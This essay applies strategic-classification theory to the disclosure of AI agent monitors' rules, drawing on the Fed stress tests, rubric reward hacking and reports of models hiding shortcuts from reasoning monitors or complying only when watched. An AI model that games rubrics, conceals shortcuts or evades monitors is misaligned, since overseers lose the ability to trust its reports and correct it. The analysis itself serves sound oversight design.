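Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe the problem as a game. A player called the Jury publishes a rule $f$ that accepts or rejects people. The other player, the Contestant, knows the rule and can change a person's features from $x$ to $\Delta(x)$ at some cost. The Jury wants its decision to match what the person deserved before the change, $h(x)$, so it tries to maximise

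$$\Pr[h(x)=f(\Delta(x))]$$

The Contestant makes a change only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than the acceptance is worth. The paper's example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home. The number of books predicts pupils' results, but once parents know the school counts them, they can buy books that nobody reads.

Suppose people need a score of 70 to pass, and 70 is also the standard they ought to meet. Passing is worth 10 to them, and each faked point costs 2. Someone with an honest score of $x$ fakes the difference if

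$$2(70-x)<10$$

which means anyone above 65. (At exactly 65 the cost equals the benefit, and Hardt and colleagues assume that people who would gain nothing stay put.) If 100 people have scores spread evenly between 50 and 100, there are two at each point, so up to 10 people pass who shouldn't.

The Jury can raise the pass mark to 75. Then only people with honest scores above 70 can reach it, even by faking, so nobody below the real standard gets in. But the 10 people with honest scores between 70 and 75 now have to fake a few points, and those who refuse or don't know how will fail.

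Let $g$ be the share of people willing to fake. A pass mark of 70 then wrongly passes $10g$ people, and a pass mark of 75 wrongly fails $10(1-g)$. If both mistakes are equally bad, raising the mark helps only when more than half of people would fake. If a wrong pass is five times as bad as a wrong fail, raising the mark helps when more than a sixth would.

A company rarely knows $g$ or the cost of faking. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with only a rough guess at the spammers' costs. It still beat a standard classifier when there was a small amount of gaming. They also proved that the best rule is easy to approximate when costs have a simple form, as in the example, but not in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows, under standard assumptions, that even a locally best rule, which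 no small change would improve, is generally too hard to compute.

### Faking a score and earning it

People can respond to a published criterion without gaming it. Suppose the monitor scores a deletion as less worrying if a second copy of the files exists. An engineer who reads this and copies the backups to another machine gets a lower score because the deletion has become safer. If he instead starts every session by permitting the agent to delete anything, the authorisation score also falls, although he hasn't thought about any particular directory.

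Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, studied when a scoring rule can encourage the effort an evaluator wants. If people can score better by shifting that effort to something else, no rule based on those scores will get them to do what the evaluator wants.

In the pass-mark example, someone with an honest score of 68 might also be able to really improve, at a cost of 3 per point. Faking the two points they need costs 4 and earning them costs 6, so they fake. If the Jury changes the measure so that each faked point costs 4, faking both costs 8, and they improve instead. Publishing the criterion then helps, because people can't work towards a standard they don't know about.

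### When secrecy backfires

When a decision rule is secret, people have to guess it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme et al., 2021) defines the price of opacity as the rule's error rate when people guess it minus its error rate when they know it, so a positive value means that secrecy made the decisions less accurate.

The table applies this to the same 100 people, assuming that everyone fakes when it seems worthwhile.

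| Actual mark | Mark people believe in | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70, published | 10 | 0 |
| 70 | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 75, published | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 72 | 0 | 10 |
| 75 | 77 | 0 | 4 |

Secrecy helps in the second row, because people aim too low and miss. In the last two rows, the Jury has already raised the mark to allow for gaming, and secrecy does harm because people who deserve to pass either stop short of 75 or wrongly conclude that they can't reach it.

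More generally, suppose secrecy changes the result for a share $q$ of people, and the published rule would have been wrong about a share $e$. At most $e$ of the changed results correct an error, and the rest introduce one, so secrecy raises the error rate by at least $q-2e$. An operator that has already made its monitor stricter to allow for gaming should therefore be wary of also hiding the rule.

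Secrecy may not last, either. Hardt et al. note that information about a classifier can leak, and that outsiders can often infer it from the classifier's decisions. People who can compare the decisions they received with those of many colleagues will presumably learn it first.

### How lawyers see the problem

Legal scholars disagree more about how much secrecy gaming justifies than about whether it happens. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, criticise the usual debate for treating automated decisions as if they applied to a static world. People change their behaviour to get a better result, the decision maker adjusts the algorithm, and people respond again. Bambauer and Zarsky show that the law already encourages some of these moves and discourages others, usually without anyone intending it. These moves have mixed effects on accuracy, fairness and autonomy, so a right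 to an explanation may make decisions fairer in one setting and less accurate in another.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that disclosure leads to harmful gaming in a narrower range of cases than companies and governments suppose. They say it depends on what is disclosed and how closely the measured features track the quality the decision maker cares about. They add that a decision maker may prefer secrecy even when disclosure would be better for society, because the decision maker isn't harmed when people are wrongly rejected.

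That last point is a good reason not to let the company decide alone. EU law already sends disputed trade-secret claims to a regulator or court, and a claim that disclosure would lead to gaming could be handled the same way. Bambauer and Zarsky's point still matters for monitors, because some of the people a monitor judges are trying to do harm, and they will read any published rule more carefully than the engineer does.

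### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The US Federal Reserve has faced this dispute over a scoring model with large sums at stake. In its annual stress tests, it estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and it uses the results to help set how much capital they must hold to absorb losses. For years it did not fully disclose the models or how it designed the recessions. Banking groups sued in December 2024, the same month the Fed announced it would revise the tests.

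On 24 October 2025 the Board proposed publishing the models, the method for designing scenarios and the scenarios for comment. Bowman (2025), the vice chair for supervision, supported the proposal in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. She argued that the old system had limited transparency, results that varied unreasonably from year to year, and no meaningful way to appeal. She said publication would give banks due process, and public comments would make the models more reliable. Another governor, Miran (2025), added in a statement of the same title that the models had never undergone the rigorous testing that disclosure brings.

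In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) refused to support the proposals. He expected banks to buy more of the risky assets whose losses the Fed's published models underestimate. Banks might also adjust their balance sheets to look safer for the stress test, or take out temporary hedges that they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. If many banks crowded into the same underestimated assets, the financial system would become more fragile. Banks might also invest less in their own risk management and rely on the Fed's models instead, creating a "model monoculture".

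Barr also warned of a one-way ratchet, in which banks object to everything that raises their requirements and say nothing about what lowers them. Appeals against a monitor's verdicts are similarly skewed towards complaints about blocks, so a company that revises its rules only in response to appeals will make the rules steadily more lenient.

Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reports that Barr preferred to weaken the link between the test and the requirement by setting capital levels separately from the test results. In the pass-mark example, this would reduce the benefit of passing. If passing were worth 4 instead of 10, only people above 68 would gain from faking. A monitor's operator could similarly have a high score lead to a review instead of an automatic ban.

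Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. According to Bao Yilong (2026), in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, they are largely the same as the proposals, and Barr cast the only vote against. The Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. From 2028 it will average each bank's last two results, which should roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements. Banks with large trading books will face two sets of market shocks, and the one that causes the larger loss will count, which makes a hedge against a single shock less useful.

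It's too early to know who was right about gaming. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in the June 2026 test, the banks' total capital fell less than in any year since a 2020 reform. But Barr had described the scenario proposed for 2026 as mild compared with earlier ones, which could explain the result without any gaming. He also complained that the proposal acknowledged gaming would increase but did not estimate its effect on capital. The Fed can't withdraw the models it has published, only replace them with materially different ones.

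### Models trained against rubrics

A bank adjusts to a scoring rule over years, whereas an AI model can adjust during training through thousands of small steps, each of which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often use an AI judge's weighted rubric score as the reward. The model doesn't need to be given the rubric to adjust to it, because the rewards carry enough information about which answers score well.

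*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways the score can rise without quality improving. The judge may give credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet. Or the judge may apply the rubric correctly, and the model may meet every criterion while getting worse at something the rubric leaves out, such as factual precision, relevance or conciseness.

A stronger judge reduces the first problem but not the second. In one run on medical questions, a model was trained with a strong judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 using the rubric preferred the trained model to the same model before training on 85.8% of the questions. Judges of the same class without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The rubric clearly no longer matched what those judges consider a good answer, though this doesn't prove that the answers got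 worse, because the judges are AI models too and may have preferences of their own.

The total can also hide a decline in one of its parts. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that scores on some dimensions of quality systematically fall during training even as the total rubric score rises. The model favours the dimensions that many criteria cover. The three weights from the backup case show how this could happen with a monitor. If irreversibility and lack of authorisation each fall by 0.2 and effect on others rises by 0.5, the total still drops by 0.06. An operator that watches only the total would think its agents had become slightly safer, even though the colleague's files were at much greater risk. Separate scores would at least show the rise in effect on others.

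Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Xia and colleagues make answers compete within each dimension, so that the dimension with the most criteria can't dominate. In chat, science and medicine, this reduced gaming and gave steadier improvement.
- They also recover missing dimensions from judgements of whole answers. This generally produced better answers than training on a single reward or simply adding several together.
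- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on quite the same rubric twice.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training starts. It points out that remedies such as dropout leave the rubric's defects in place.

*Rubric Dropout* also describes a way to detect gaming that an operator could borrow. Every 20 training steps, the judge that sets the rewards and a stronger judge from a different model family both score the model's answers to questions unlike those in training. If the gap between their scores widens, or the first judge accepts more and more criteria that the second rejects, the model is probably learning to game the first judge. The stronger judge can also be wrong, so the gap is a warning and not a measure of true quality.

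### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes what can happen when training penalises a model's written reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any released model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting the reward without properly doing the task) had accidentally applied to the reasoning too.

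Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by words associated with them, fell by 61%, but features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by about a tenth. A monitor that read the reasoning would have found fewer shortcuts to flag even though the model took more of them. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This is one small-scale comparison, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

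*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is encouraging, but Google's run is a reason to test such improvements by checking what models do rather than what they write about it.

### Explaining a verdict and training on it

The same verdict carries very different risks of gaming depending on whether it is only shown to the agent or also used in training. A blocked agent that sees which condition it failed can use that information for the rest of the session, but its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. If a developer turns the verdict into a reward or penalty, training changes the weights and therefore what the model tends to do in every later session.

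The evidence on explanations is fairly good. Specific objections helped capable agents in FormalJudge's retry experiment, and MetaPermit's specific refusals did not weaken security. An agent could still use repeated explanations to probe a rule within one session, though denial limits in coding agents restrict how often it can try.

Training on verdicts is more dangerous. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing its task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose breaking the rule earns 10 more than obeying it, and getting caught costs 40. Breaking the rule pays if

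$$10-40d>0$$

where $d$ is the chance of getting caught, so it pays whenever $d$ is below 25%. A monitor that catches 30% of violations makes obedience the better choice. But if training also makes the agent harder to catch, and $d$ falls to 20%, breaking the rule is worth 2 on average, and further training encourages it.

Baum concludes that more training of this kind can make an agent less safe, and that a better monitor reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A similar argument applies to reasoning that is never directly rewarded or penalised. If a convenient misreading of the rules leads to more reward, training favours the misreading. This is an analysis of incentives, not an experiment, and a monitor that catches nearly everything would change those incentives. Google's run is some evidence that the concern is realistic.

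A monitor's explanations can later end up in training data. If a developer trains on sessions in which an agent was blocked, tried something else and finished the task, the model learns whatever got past the monitor, whether or not it was acceptable. The operator should find out whether its sessions are used for training, and keep verdict records out unless someone has checked that the later action was acceptable. Similarly, an agent rewarded for every successful appeal would learn what persuades reviewers, even when it isn't true.

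### What to disclose, to whom and when

An engineer can challenge a verdict without seeing everything that would help someone game the monitor, so companies don't have to treat disclosure as a single decision, as they often do. The table shows one way to divide the information into what to disclose and what to withhold.

| Item | Who receives it, and when | Effect on gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Everyone they apply to, in advance | Small if the criteria are costly to fake, large if they are cheap |
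| Weights | Auditors and representatives of affected people, on request | Shows which criterion is worth the most effort to change |
| Threshold | Auditors on request, and the challenger during an appeal | Shows how little change is enough |
| Reasons for one case | The affected person and the agent, with the verdict | Reveals the rules gradually, over many cases |
| Evidence | The affected person with the verdict, redacted, and the reviewer in full | Small, since it records what has already happened |

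Of these, the threshold is the most useful to someone gaming the rule and the easiest to replace. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), people put in enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability and no more, so an exact threshold tells them when to stop. The engineer mainly needs to know whether winning his point would lift the block. The company could tell him that correcting the finding on authorisation would be enough by itself. He could then decide whether to appeal without the company disclosing a weight or a threshold.

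Disclosing exact scores requires similar care, since they can reveal the weights. For the agent, the name of the failed condition is enough. The engineer should be able to get the exact scores when he appeals, because otherwise he can't check the sum.

How much a company should disclose also depends on who is asking. It can tell its own engineers more than it tells strangers, since it knows who they are and can discipline anyone who abuses the information. Someone banned for running a fraud will use a detailed explanation to avoid detection next time. But a person mistakenly banned for the same reason needs that explanation most, and the company can't tell the two apart before the appeal. It can still show both of them the evidence about their own conduct, since a fraudster mostly knows it already and an honest person can rebut it.

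### Checks that work after disclosure

The best protection is a criterion that is harder to fake than to satisfy. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message with a link to malware. Without the link, the message is useless to the spammer, so he gains nothing by knowing that the filter looks for it. In the backup case, the monitor could count a second copy of the files only if a program finds it on another machine and confirms that it matches the original. An agent could then lower the score only by making a real copy. An agent's own statement that a copy exists should get no weight, because the agent can say so without copying anything.

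Some criteria can't be made harder to game without also burdening honest people. If the company requires a permission to name the directory, a blanket permission no longer works, but every careful engineer has to type out the name. That extra work seems reasonable for a permanent deletion but excessive for a temporary file.

Random audits make gaming riskier without hiding the rule. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) treats the risk of an audit as something that models of strategic classification have left out. Suppose the Jury audits 10% of the people who pass a published mark of 70, and an audit always reveals a faked score. Anyone caught loses the pass, worth 10, and pays a penalty of 50. Faking $k$ points is then worth it only if

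$$0.9\times 10-0.1\times 50-2k>0$$

that is, if $k$ is below 2. Before the audits, people above 65 could profitably fake a pass, and now only those above 68 can. The audits don't fail any honest person as long as they are accurate, which is their main advantage over raising the mark.

For a company's engineers, the penalty might be losing the right to run agents without approval for each action. An agent has no salary or reputation to lose. A developer could penalise it in training, but an audit that catches only some violations would then create the incentive Baum describes. It's safer to use audits of agents to find and fix bad criteria.

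An operator can also keep additional checks secret, and models do respond to the possibility of hidden checks. Apollo Research published reasoning in which a model, told not to use code for intermediate steps, noted that someone might see its tool calls and decided to comply. In another example, a model given an impossible coding task wondered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer. The first model decided to follow its instruction, but a model that complies because someone might be looking may stop complying once it concludes that nobody is.

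A secret check that decides a verdict conflicts with the right to challenge it, because the engineer can't answer a criterion he doesn't know exists. A company that left a decisive criterion out of its explanation would also struggle to meet the EU court's demand for the principles "actually applied". A secret check should therefore only send the case to a reviewer, who decides it under the published criteria. The operator could also use the check like the second judge in *Rubric Dropout*, comparing its results with the monitor's over many cases and revising the published criteria when the gap widens.

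Delaying publication suits material that becomes less useful for gaming the monitor over time. An operator could publish its old test cases and detailed scoring instructions once it has replaced them, so that researchers can check how the monitor used to behave. This works only if the replacements are really different, since publishing the old versions would expose any weak point the new ones share. The delay should apply only to the public. The engineer needs the reasons for his block while the backups are still waiting, and the colleague needs hers before the company permanently erases the deleted files.
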